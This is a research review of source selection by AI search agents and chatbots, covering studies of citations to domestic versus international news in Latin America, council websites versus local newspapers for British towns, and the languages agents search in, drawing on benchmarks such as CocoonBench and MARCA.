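The Latin American audit tested small or old models. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's in July 2024. The researchers queried the models through their APIs and asked single questions with no follow-up. They set Perplexity to use little search context. An agent that searches over several rounds could find local outlets that these models missed, unless early results from international outlets shaped its later searches.

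Each system answered each question once for each type of user. The confidence intervals, which come from resampling these answers, show how much the results depend on the particular events, but not how much a model's sources would change if someone asked the same question again. With 1,901 events, this variation probably averages out in the overall figures. It matters more for a single country such as Peru, which has 108 events.

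The figures for GPT-4o mini are the hardest to compare with the others because they cover only cited pages. Leaving out uncited pages can lower the effective number. Suppose two searches return {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, giving an effective number of 4.5. If the model cites only A and B each time, the number falls to 2, even though the search results are just as varied. This may explain some of GPT-4o mini's low diversity.

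A domestic outlet is not necessarily a better source. The audit did not check whether the answers were correct, and a domestic site may reprint an international agency's report or be under government control. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) found that 16.7% of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of that difference.

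Kerche and colleagues recommend a balance of local and international sources. By that standard, a lower share of domestic sources is a problem mainly when an answer leaves out facts or views that only local outlets report. Someone would have to read the answers alongside the local coverage to find such cases.

### Why models might return fewer domestic outlets

The audit can't show at which step the models lost domestic outlets. But Kerche and colleagues note that new EU duties on ChatGPT's search could give researchers the data to find out.

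Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* reports that Copilot's answers to political questions in Swedish lacked Swedish news outlets, which researchers attributed to publishers blocking AI crawlers. Copilot often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead. If large Latin American newspapers also block AI crawlers but admit Google's search crawler, the models would return less domestic news than Google even if they ranked pages fairly. A licensing deal might solve that problem, but a better model would not.

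### What newer systems do

Nobody seems to have repeated the Latin American comparison with current agents, but audits of newer systems in other regions are relevant. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reports by six regional BBC services, each in its own language. Four of the six models answered more than 90% correctly, which shows that newer systems can find recent news in several languages.

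Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, and every model did worst in Hindi. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language sources, which the models used, gave 10–12%. The test counted their answers as wrong because its answer key came from the BBC article, but it doesn't establish which figure is right.

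Failing to find relevant material, or finding a different source with different details, accounted for 71.5% of all errors, so poor search is a better explanation than a weak grasp of Hindi. The good scores in French and Turkish also suggest that using a language other than English is not enough to cause the problem. Suzgun and colleagues did not test Spanish or Portuguese, and they regard the BBC as a favourable case because search engines index it well. A provincial newspaper in Peru would probably be harder to find.

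The language of a question can greatly affect the share of local sources in an AI answer. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They collected answers to health questions in May 2026 and counted a source as local if its web address had the country's own ending. When they asked in the local language instead of English, the local share rose from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan and from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea. For questions in English, it was 48.2% in Australia, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. This method misses local sites that use .com, so the true shares are probably higher.

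Asking in the local language helped a lot in Asia, while local-language users lost the most domestic news in Latin America. These findings are compatible because Zha and Chang compared AI answers in two languages, whereas Kerche and colleagues compared AI models with search engines in the same language. Someone in Chile might therefore get more Chilean sources from an AI model by asking in Spanish, but still fewer than from a search engine.

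Carragher has the widest evidence on concentration, covering seven AI systems and 77 countries. Concentration here is the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of citations. The inverse of that sum is again an effective number of outlets, so doubling the concentration halves that number. For five systems with enough data, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as web traffic to the same outlets in the typical country. The comparison is with what people read, not with search engines, and most of the evidence comes from prompts in English. Carragher also warns that some extra concentration may be unavoidable when a system cites only a few sources per answer.

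### Why another study found AI search less concentrated

Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result in December 2025. All six AI search tools they studied spread citations across websites slightly more evenly than Google and Bing did, and 37% of the domains in the study appeared only in the AI tools' citations.

Other studies also find that AI search uses sources outside the usual results. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40% of the links in Google's AI summaries were missing from the top 100 ordinary Google results it collected. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that these summaries and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google search to draw on popular websites.

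The evidence that AI citations are more evenly spread is weaker than the overall result suggests. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines, and ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google. For Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode, the difference could easily be due to chance. In addition, 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's cited no website, which Zhang and colleagues suspect affected the result. When a system cites few pages in total, many domains appear only once, which makes the spread look even.

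The two studies also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index, which is 0 when every cited domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of them. The index ignores how many domains there are. Suppose that two systems each give 20,000 answers, with one outlet per answer:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 10 | 100 |
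| Citations per outlet | 2,000 each | 300 each for 50 outlets, 100 each for the other 50 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of outlets | About 10 | About 80 |

X is less concentrated than Y by the Gini index but much less diverse by the effective number. An AI tool could therefore spread its citations more evenly than a search engine while relying on far fewer outlets.

The questions also differed, as many of the American queries that Zhang and colleagues used were about entertainment or sport. Their study counted every kind of website, and a tool that cites hundreds of small fan sites could still use the same few news agencies for every question about Colombia. In the study's news data, ChatGPT favoured Reuters and the Associated Press more than Google and Bing did.

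Both studies included Grok 3. It was less concentrated than Google and Bing on the American queries, but less diverse than all three search engines on English questions about Latin America. Differences in questions and measures may therefore explain more of the disagreement than the choice of models.

AI search may also draw on a narrower range of sources for obscure subjects than for popular ones. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared 108 queries about popular entities with 108 about niche ones and found that AI engines relied on a concentrated, shared set of sources for the niche group. Local events in El Salvador may resemble that group. Testing this would require asking about both popular and niche subjects and applying both measures to the answers.

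## British towns: council websites preferred to local newspapers

The Latin American audit measured whether news came from the right country. British towns allow a narrower test of whether an agent finds sources from the right town when almost everyone there publishes in English. In October 2026, Searchable, which sells services to help organisations appear in AI answers, released a study of questions about British towns. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%, according to *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette.

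### What Searchable tested

Searchable's researchers asked the same 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, covering crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, events and where to find local news. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two features of Google search, AI Mode and the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary results. Asking every question once on all five takes 10,000 prompts, so the reported total of 30,000 suggests that they asked everything three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight per prompt, to some 10,000 websites.

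Official sources were especially common in answers about crime, 95.9% of which cited a police force's website. Local newspapers ranked low even among news sources. Only one local title, Wales Online, was among the 20 that ChatGPT cited most, in 18th place behind several national titles, Wikipedia and Facebook.

The 0.9% figure is hard to interpret because Waugh also gives ChatGPT's use of local newspapers as 21.2% and of national ones as 18.8%, and these percentages can't all be shares of the same thing. Perhaps local news was the main source for 0.9% of questions but appeared somewhere in about a fifth of the answers. On any reading, ChatGPT used official sources far more than local newspapers, but the study doesn't show that it almost never cites a local newspaper.

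Searchable also has a commercial interest in the result, which gives organisations a reason to pay for help with AI search. So does another of its studies, described in 365 Retail's *Nearly Two-Thirds of UK High Street Retailers Suffer from AI Chatbot Inaccuracies*, in which AI chatbots got at least one fact wrong for 64% of the retailers tested. The counts may still be right, but no independent group seems to have repeated them.

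ChatGPT doesn't seem to avoid news in general. *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* (Constantin, 2026) reports data from the marketing software company Semrush showing that ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI search tools do.

### What a council's website leaves out

A council's web page is both a sub-national and a primary source, like the district notice about school closures in Kurigram. Judged by its use of such sources, ChatGPT did well on British towns. But many of the questions were about the council itself, and an answer based on its website relies on the council's account of its own conduct.

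In an invented example, a district council's planning committee votes 6–5 to allow 200 homes on a school playing field, although the council's planning officers recommended refusal. A resident asks an AI agent why the council approved the homes and who objected.

| Source | Would probably contain | Would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Council press release | The number of affordable homes, a quotation from the council leader | The officers' advice, the narrow vote |
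| Council planning file | The plans, the officers' report, letters of objection, the conditions attached to approval | The argument in the meeting, events outside the formal process |
| Local newspaper's report | The argument in the meeting, interviews with residents and the developer, earlier disputes over the site | The full conditions and technical reports |
| National newspaper | Nothing, unless the dispute became national news | Almost everything |

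The press release and the planning file are both official, but they contain different information. An agent using the press release would give only the case for the homes, while one using the file could report the objections and the officers' advice. The file is harder to use, as it may consist of dozens of scanned documents behind a search form. Searchable's 81.3% doesn't separate the two sources, so it can't show how one-sided ChatGPT's answers were.

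The council's planning file is the better source for some questions. A builder who wants the exact conditions should read the decision notice, because a newspaper's summary may contain mistakes. If a committee member had once worked for the developer, the council's register of interests might show it, but probably only a reporter would think to compare the register with the vote.

Councils also can't publish information about problems they don't know about. In *Local news provision and local public service performance*, a study on the UK government's website, a slight majority of the council officials interviewed said local newspapers can alert them to new issues, with examples ranging from potholes to the local causes of homelessness. One official said a newspaper had warned the council about misinformation that would otherwise have caused a riot.

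Council websites can also be badly out of date. An AI search tool that Medway Council in Kent launched for its site almost immediately began returning very old material, according to Local Authority's *Medway’s new AI search fell over almost immediately*.

Telling agents to prefer local news would create a different risk, because some sites only pretend to be local newspapers. A council's government web address is much harder to fake. In October 2026, the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one article from a network of fake local news sites in about half of its answers. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

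### Why local newspapers lose out

A publisher that blocks an AI company's crawler can disappear from that company's answers. The think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links for *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*. The BBC never appeared on ChatGPT or Gemini, but Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of responses and Perplexity in 36%, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. OpenAI replied that it respects publishers' choices, which suggests the BBC had opted out.

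Some local newspapers may have done the same, though presumably not Wales Online. Searchable's data could help test this, because a newspaper that blocks OpenAI but allows Google's search crawler should be missing from ChatGPT and still appear in AI Overviews.

Paywalls are a weaker explanation, at least for council news. The Manchester Evening News sells subscriptions but keeps breaking news and public-interest reporting free, according to a speech by its editor, Sarah Lester, summarised in *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Other newspapers may charge for such stories, but a paywall can't explain why an agent would skip a free one.

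An agent can't cite an article that nobody wrote. Joshi Herrmann, who runs a group of local news titles, told a UK Parliament committee that local news had lost far more revenue than national news and had laid off many more staff as a result. The surviving newspapers also have reasons to cover celebrities instead of planning committees, which are unlikely to draw as many readers. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Jeremy Clarkson, Meghan, Harry and Oxford Mail traffic success* that stories about celebrities such as Jeremy Clarkson and Prince Harry helped to drive the Oxford Mail's web traffic in August 2026.

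A researcher could find out how much a shortage of local outlets matters by matching Searchable's 100 towns with the database behind the Public Interest News Foundation's *UK Local News Report* (2025), which maps local news provision. If ChatGPT rarely cites local newspapers even in towns that have several, a shortage can't be the main cause.

OpenAI's licensing agreements with publishers favour large titles. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a deal under which ChatGPT offers extended summaries of the Guardian's reporting (OpenAI, 2025). The Guardian later appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test, more than any other outlet. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, informally checked a set of ChatGPT searches and found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from sources without OpenAI deals.

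A licensing deal doesn't guarantee citations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* names 14 publishing partners, including News Corp, which owns the Sun, yet the Sun appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test. The list includes no British local newspaper group, though OpenAI says any publisher can choose to appear in its search. Licensing may help to explain why the Guardian is chosen over a local newspaper, but not why a council's website is, since councils have no journalism to license.

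Search engines can rank local reporting below copies of the same news from elsewhere. After the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue in Manchester, the Manchester Evening News had 28 journalists on the story, but Lester said its coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results, below international publications that carried agency reports. Google later apologised. At ten results per page, page eight starts at the 71st result, but ChatGPT received only about 14 results per query in the conversations Amani and colleagues studied.

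This problem is older than AI search. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that earlier audits of ordinary search engines found that a few popular outlets received most of the news links. Lester, however, has an interest in better placement for her newspaper. A good position on Google may also not be enough to get a newspaper cited by AI. In *Google rankings still matter*, Wilson-Beales (2026) describes an analysis of 76 UK news brands which found that Google rankings and AI citations do not fully match.

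A better explanation for why councils come first may be that ChatGPT now limits some of its background queries to sites it already treats as reliable. It does this with the "site:" command, which restricts a search to one website. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, thinks this is a way to reduce spam. If ChatGPT searches only the council's website, no newspaper can appear in the results, however well it ranks elsewhere.

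ChatGPT also seems inclined to cite organisations' own websites when answering questions about them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations to providers' own websites, while Gemini gave 83% to third parties. ChatGPT also cited an average of two pages per answer, compared with ten for Gemini. If one of two citations goes to the council, only one is left for a newspaper. These queries weren't about British towns, so the same tendency may not explain Searchable's result, but it fits better than the explanations that concern only publishers.

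### Why a country's web address is a poor guide

*Local vs Global AI Citations* (Solis, 2026) measures the use of local sources more broadly. Solis, a search marketing consultant, adapted one set of prompts on ten topics to several countries and counted how many citations went to websites with the national address ending (.uk, .es or .br).

| Country | All three systems | ChatGPT | Google AI Mode | Gemini |
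|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41.4% | 41.3% | 27.5% | 51.7% |
| UK | 38.3% | 40.8% | 26.3% | 26.4% |
| Spain | 24.0% | 24.8% | 22.6% | 16.6% |

The combined figures mostly reflect ChatGPT's citations. For the UK total to reach 38.3%, ChatGPT must have supplied roughly four fifths of the citations. AI Mode's figures are low partly because 19% to 45% of its citations go to Google and YouTube. Excluding those two sites, AI Mode has the highest local share of the three systems in both the UK and Spain.

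An address ending can identify a country but not a town. For a question about Leeds, a Cornwall Council page would count as local because its address ends in .uk, while a Guardian article about Leeds would not, because it is on theguardian.com. Spain's low share may therefore mean that Spanish publishers use .com more often, as El País does, or that questions in Spanish bring up pages from Latin America. The figures can't distinguish these explanations from a real shortage of Spanish sources.

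The measure also mixes very different kinds of website. Governments, public services, universities and financial organisations made up 31–46% of ChatGPT's local share, depending on the country. The topics included personal finance, home improvement and cars, so a British bank's advice page would count as much as a newspaper. Brazil's 41.4% is therefore not comparable with Kerche and colleagues' domestic shares, which cover only news outlets.

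### States and counties elsewhere

No academic study appears to have compared official and journalistic sources in AI answers about states, districts or counties. The closest work, *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from official statistics, local Reddit forums and local news articles. The best models got 56.8% of the narrative questions right and fewer than 15.5% of the numerical ones.

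Web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but lowered the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better. The test scored answers without classifying their sources, so it can't show whether the GPT models did worse because they found the wrong kind of page. But Gao and colleagues note that search engines rarely index small local outlets and municipal reports fully.

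Chatbots cite official sources less often in some American tests than in the British one. In a study reported by CyberScoop, chatbots linked to a state's election website less than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. With a link to the official list, voters could have checked for missing names.

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that government sources made up 35.8% of citations in answers about nursing homes, 10.4% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. Nearly all the government citations for nursing homes went to a federal site that compares their quality, and web search improved the nursing home recommendations. For doctors, the model found mostly marketing and appointment-booking pages, and search made no clear difference to the quality of recommendations. An official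 source can therefore be useful, especially when it comes from a regulator and not from the organisation under discussion.

Even an official page may come from the wrong authority. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a collection of American local laws, warns that a system must work out whether city, county or state rules apply. In much of England, responsibility is similarly split between district councils, which decide most planning applications, and county councils, which maintain most roads. If an agent answered a question about potholes from the district council's website, Searchable's method would still count the source as official.

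## Which languages an agent chooses to search in

An agent can research a British town entirely in English. For most other places, it has to choose which languages to search in, usually without telling the user. This choice affects many people because, according to OpenAI, over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English.

### How often ChatGPT searches in English

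The largest set of figures comes from Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Rudzki's *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* (February 2026) draws on the company's records of over 10 million prompts and 20 million background queries. Rudzki kept only prompts whose language matched the connection's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland, because someone asking in German from London might want international results.

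English accounted for 43% of the background queries for non-English prompts, and 78% of the runs included at least one English query. That second figure ranged from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. (One passage says that every non-English session included an English search, which contradicts the 78% and is probably a slip.)

These figures are consistent with Rudzki's observation that ChatGPT usually starts in the user's language and then adds English. If runs with and without English had similar numbers of queries, English made up about 55% of the queries in the runs that used it (43 divided by 78). Peec AI counted between 2.3 and 2.8 background queries per prompt in late January 2026, so a typical run with English would have had one or two English queries and about one in the user's language.

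The prompts came from customers of Peec AI, which runs them daily in an automated browser, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*. Peec AI hasn't said what the prompts were about. Companies that pay to track their brands probably ask mostly about products, so the 43% may not hold for questions about floods or elections. Nobody seems to have checked the figures independently. The donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied could help, but their analysis left out non-English searches.

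OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain how ChatGPT picks the language of a query. Rudzki guesses that it favors English because English pages have more links and citations, which make them look more authoritative, and because searching the largest part of the web lowers the risk of finding nothing good.

A query in the right language can also lose its local focus. When Rudzki asked ChatGPT in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands, it sent one query in English and one in Spanish, but it added the word "globales" ("global") to the Spanish query, and its answer named no Spanish brands. Someone counting only query languages would classify the Spanish query as local.

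### When searching in English helps

Adding English can widen a search, especially when the user's language has few pages on the subject. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) searched Google for information about clinical cases in six languages. Google returned nothing for 54.8% of the Basque queries and 31.4% of the Kazakh ones. Cohere's search tool returned nothing for only 17.7% of the Basque queries, so part of the shortage is due to the search engine rather than a lack of pages on the web.

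Google returned results for every Spanish and French medical query, averaging about nine per query, the same as for English. Yet in Peec AI's data, ChatGPT added English searches to two thirds of the Spanish runs. If other subjects resemble medicine, a shortage of Spanish pages can't explain this, although English pages may still be better on some subjects.

Searching in English is less useful when the only complete source is local. If the list of closed schools in Kurigram exists only in Bengali, English queries are unlikely to find it, even if they return many other pages. When an agent sends only two or three queries, each one in English leaves fewer for Bengali.

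English sources can also displace local ones that the search engine has found. *AI Citation drift*, a study by the search analytics company SISTRIX, collected AI answers every week from December 2025 to April 2026. For German prompts, 68% of the sources that ChatGPT kept citing were in English, while 80% of those that Google's AI Mode kept citing were in German. The 68% describes a small and unusual group of sources, because ChatGPT replaced 74% of its cited domains each week, and for the median prompt no domain lasted all 17 weeks. It therefore doesn't establish SISTRIX's conclusion that Germans who ask ChatGPT a question mostly get answers drawn from English sources. The contrast with AI Mode still suggests that plenty of German pages were available to cite.

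### Changes in ChatGPT since February 2026

ChatGPT has switched models several times since Rudzki's analysis. On 23 May 2026, GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5 mini for the German prompts that SISTRIX tracks. Within 48 hours, the distribution of citations across domains shifted by 47%, compared with 1–2% on an ordinary day. Citations of the newspaper Die Welt doubled, and those of the Frankfurter Allgemeine more than doubled. International job and travel sites such as Indeed and Tripadvisor lost about half of their citations.

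SISTRIX describes this as a shift towards German sources, but it is unclear whether English sources lost ground overall. Reddit, where most of the content is in English, gained about 7,000 citations per 10,000 answers, roughly four times the combined gain of the twelve German sites on SISTRIX's list of the biggest winners. SISTRIX can't tell whether the new model caused the shift or whether OpenAI changed the search system at the same time.

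In August, GPT-5.6 became the default model for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. According to Peec AI, the share of prompts for which ChatGPT ran only one round of searches fell from 94.0% to 43.5%, and the number of sources it retrieved per prompt rose from about 12 to 24. Searchable counted 40 times as many answers with three background queries in August as in July.

The share of queries restricted to a single website also rose, from 0.3% to 23% in Peec AI's data. Willison, a software developer, cites figures of 16–17% from another tracking company, Promptwatch. If ChatGPT restricts a search to a Polish ministry's website, it will probably have to search in Polish to find much. But it can only target a site it can already identify, which is more likely for a national ministry than for a provincial weekly.

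More rounds of searching give ChatGPT more chances to use the local language, but also more chances to switch to English, as it tended to do after the first query. None of these companies has published the languages of the newer queries. The 43% may be out of date, because Peec AI's documentation still gives the February figures and ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6.

### Tasks that need more than one language

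Records of ChatGPT's queries can show which languages it used, but not which ones it needed. CocoonBench, a benchmark released in November 2026 by Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent, specifies the languages needed for each of its 200 tasks.

The tasks come from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things and the relations between them. Each task describes its answer through two or more clues, and each clue depends on a person, place or thing that the question doesn't name. Zeng and colleagues checked that only one answer fits all the clues and that several would fit if any clue were removed. They also required that the hidden people and places that make a task multilingual have no usable English or Chinese name in the database.

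One task is to identify the country of a town that has a church named after the Archangel Gabriel and a village where a hieromonk (a monk who is also a priest) was born. The town is Čelinac, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The database has the church's name in French but not Serbian, and the name of the monk, Iguman Antonije, in Serbian but not French.

A language cover is a set of languages that together name everything the agent must find. The size of the smallest such set is

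τ(R) = min { |L| : L ⊆ 𝓛 and L ∩ Λ(v) ≠ ∅ for every v in R }

Here R is the set of hidden entities, 𝓛 is the set of languages the benchmark supports, and Λ(v) is the set of languages in which the entity v has a usable name. L is a candidate set of languages, and |L| is its size. The condition L ∩ Λ(v) ≠ ∅ means that v has a usable name in at least one language in L.

For the Čelinac task, R contains the church and the monk. The database has a French name for the church but not for the monk, and a Serbian name for the monk but not for the church, so the task needs both languages and τ(R) = 2. If the database also had a Serbian name for the church, Serbian alone would be enough and τ(R) would be 1. Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks with τ(R) of at least 2, and four fifths of the tasks need exactly two languages.

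A church in a mainly Serb town almost certainly has a Serbian name, even if Wikidata doesn't list one. The language cover therefore reflects only the names recorded in Wikidata, and an agent searching the web may need fewer languages.

Another task shows that a search can depend on switching languages. AI agents were given clues about a judicial official and a veterinarian who died in the same Soviet labour camp system, and had to find the present name of the settlement it was run from. When Zeng and colleagues searched with the clues in English and Chinese, they found other camps. A search in Latvian identified the veterinarian, Teodors Ermansons, and the camp, Vyatlag. A search in Russian about Vyatlag then gave the settlement's name, Lesnoy. The agents answered correctly in only 9 of 30 runs.

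### How ten models did

Zeng and colleagues gave each task to ten models in English, in Chinese and in a third language linked to one of the clues. The agents used Google Search and had up to six hours per task. Averaged over the three language versions, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 69.7% of its answers right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 33.8%. Neither English nor Chinese prompts gave the best results across all the models.

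The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by the first stage at which the run had failed.

| First failure | Share of classified errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the prompt language or fell back on English | 5.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 sent 439 queries about an art gallery, all in English |
| Searched in other languages, but none that the task needed | 22.2% | The clues to a river were in Hungarian and Slovak, but Claude Opus 4.8 searched in Russian |
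| Used only some of the needed languages | 37.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 sent 36 queries in Ukrainian but none in Dutch |
| Used all the needed languages but didn't find all the evidence | 32.3% | Claude Opus 4.8 found a Ukrainian ornithologist but not the second clue's entity |
| Found strong evidence of the answer but still got it wrong | 1.9% | The page about the answer appeared in Kimi K3's search results, but it never opened the page |

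Agents that failed had seldom searched in only one language; far more often, they had tried others but missed at least one that the task required. The classification is generous, because it counts an agent as having used a language after a single query or page in it.

The models differed in where they failed. The first three rows account for 80.7% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model, while the fourth row accounts for 54.7% of Kimi K3's. These are shares of each model's own errors, so Claude's high figure doesn't mean that it missed languages more often than weaker models did.

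### Many successful runs also missed a language

Zeng and colleagues classified both successful and unsuccessful runs by whether the agent had searched in every needed language. Their percentages imply that about 72% of successful runs had not, compared with 66% of unsuccessful runs. This suggests that searching in all the needed languages would not eliminate two thirds of the errors.

About 59% of the runs that missed a needed language still got the right answer, compared with about 52% of those that used every needed language. Hard tasks probably led agents to search longer and try more languages before failing, so using more languages presumably didn't make them worse.

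Agents can succeed without searching in all the listed languages if the web has names that Wikidata lacks, or if the model already knows part of the answer. Zeng and colleagues removed tasks when a search in one language exposed the answer, but they checked with a fixed set of queries. An agent that sends hundreds of its own queries may find a shortcut that this check missed.

Correct runs nevertheless tended to search more, and earlier, in the needed languages. In the median correct run, 25.0% of the queries were in a needed language, compared with 13.7% in the median incorrect one. Among runs that used a needed language, the correct ones typically did so by their fourth search action and the incorrect ones by their sixth. These differences could also reflect easier tasks, since plain clues may make it easier to work out which language to use. Testing the cause would require making some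 agents search in the needed languages and comparing their accuracy with that of agents left to choose.

### Asking in a language related to the task

The third version of each task allows a partial test of this kind. For Čelinac, the question was in French, the language of the church's name in the database. Zeng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task and found that agents used all the needed languages more often with the third version, by 18.4 percentage points over Chinese prompts and 15.3 points over English ones. But accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than with Chinese prompts and 0.7 points higher than with English ones, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

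The kinds of errors changed more than the accuracy did. Far fewer runs stopped after covering only some of the languages, but wrong-language errors rose by 12 to 13 points. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the language of the prompt gives the agent a starting point but can also lead it to a plausible but incorrect language.

Part of the change comes from how runs are classified. A run counts as partial coverage only if it uses a needed language other than the prompt's. One task about a church in Ukraine required searches in Dutch and Polish. When the prompt was in English, Claude Opus 4.8 sent 22 queries in Polish and none in Dutch, so the run counted as partial coverage. When the prompt was in Polish, it sent 47 queries in Ukrainian, 16 in Russian and again none in Dutch. That run counted as a wrong-language error because Polish, as the prompt language, no longer earned credit.

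### What CocoonBench leaves out

CocoonBench can't measure how often real questions need several languages, because Zeng and colleagues built every task to need them. The Kurigram question needs only Bengali, and questions that depend on one local language are probably much more common than puzzles that combine a French name with a Serbian one. An agent that fails the puzzles might do well on single-language questions, or it might fail those too because it lacks a local search index.

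The choice of languages also limits what readers can conclude from the results about much of the world. The third versions of the tasks use 33 languages, most of them European and none from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Even when an agent searches in a language, the retriever may rank pages in that language badly. Lu and colleagues isolate this problem by translating the same evidence into twelve languages.

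The ten models came out between April and August 2026, and nobody seems to have published CocoonBench results for later ones. There is newer work on training agents to choose languages. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to search documents in several languages, with a separate collection for each language. At each step, the agent picks a language and searches that collection for exact words, without a retriever to rank the results.

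Searching in the right language may not be enough when the search requires an exact match. A name can have several spellings in another alphabet, and the agent's translation may match none of them. When the agents translated names themselves, 32.2% of their searches returned nothing, compared with 24.3% when they reused names from documents the system had already found. If a search returned nothing, the system looked for the name in the English collection, where an article may also give the local spelling needed for a local-language search.

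Training raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions to 40.6%, compared with 37.1% for the best earlier method. Accuracy also rose in languages left out of the training, from 35.6% to 37.6%. Agents can therefore learn to search better across languages, but these gains are small, and the experiment used prepared collections instead of the live web.

### The same questions in English and Portuguese

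Changing the language seems to harm answers to ordinary questions much less. For *MARCA*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 questions in English and Portuguese that require a list of facts, such as the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. They tested 14 models on the live web, asked every question three times, and scored each answer against a checklist. They used two set-ups, one in which a single model did all the searching and one in which it divided the question among helper agents.

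Averaged over the 14 models, scores were about one point lower in Portuguese when one model did all the work, and under two points lower with helpers. The strongest models scored close to 90% in both languages. Some models did much worse in Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 82.8% to 73.3% when working alone, but only from 83.1% to 82.0% with helpers. Gemini's problem was probably how it organised a long search rather than how well it understood Portuguese, since the questions were the same.

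The gap could be small even if the models found no Brazilian sources. The Golden Globes winners are the same in every language, so a model could translate the question, search in English and answer correctly. Almeida and colleagues suspect that some models do this. They point out that this approach fails when the answer depends on Portuguese sources, as it may for questions about Brazilian government posts or the Copa Libertadores football tournament. They didn't report separate scores for such questions, and the 52 questions in total may include too few of them to show whether the models do worse on them.

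CocoonBench selects entities that have no English name, while MARCA includes many facts that English pages cover well, so the two test nearly opposite cases. Questions about a provincial election or a district hospital probably fall between them.

### Language and location

An agent can also infer a user's country from their connection. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) varied this location separately from the language of the question. The experiment consisted of 234 runs on 29 and 30 August 2026, most of them on ChatGPT's website without logging in. Żatuchin connected from Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn and asked for accounting software for freelancers, repeating each question six times. The table shows how often ChatGPT named one leading supplier from the country.

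| Connection | Local supplier | Asked in English | Asked in the official language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Lexware | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Oslo | Fiken | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | Paraşüt | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Merit Aktiva | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The English answers named mostly international products, such as FreshBooks and QuickBooks. An international product appeared in only 1 of the 24 runs in the official languages. In two of the six English runs from Tallinn, ChatGPT noted that Estonian tax rules favour a locally focused system, then recommended only foreign ones.

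Location determined which country's suppliers ChatGPT named. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, the answers were in Turkish but mostly recommended German products. Lexware appeared in five of six runs and Paraşüt in one. Asked in Russian from Tallinn, ChatGPT named international suppliers in all six runs, Estonian ones in four, and Russian ones in none. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who wants to know what people use in Turkey is therefore better off naming the country in the question.

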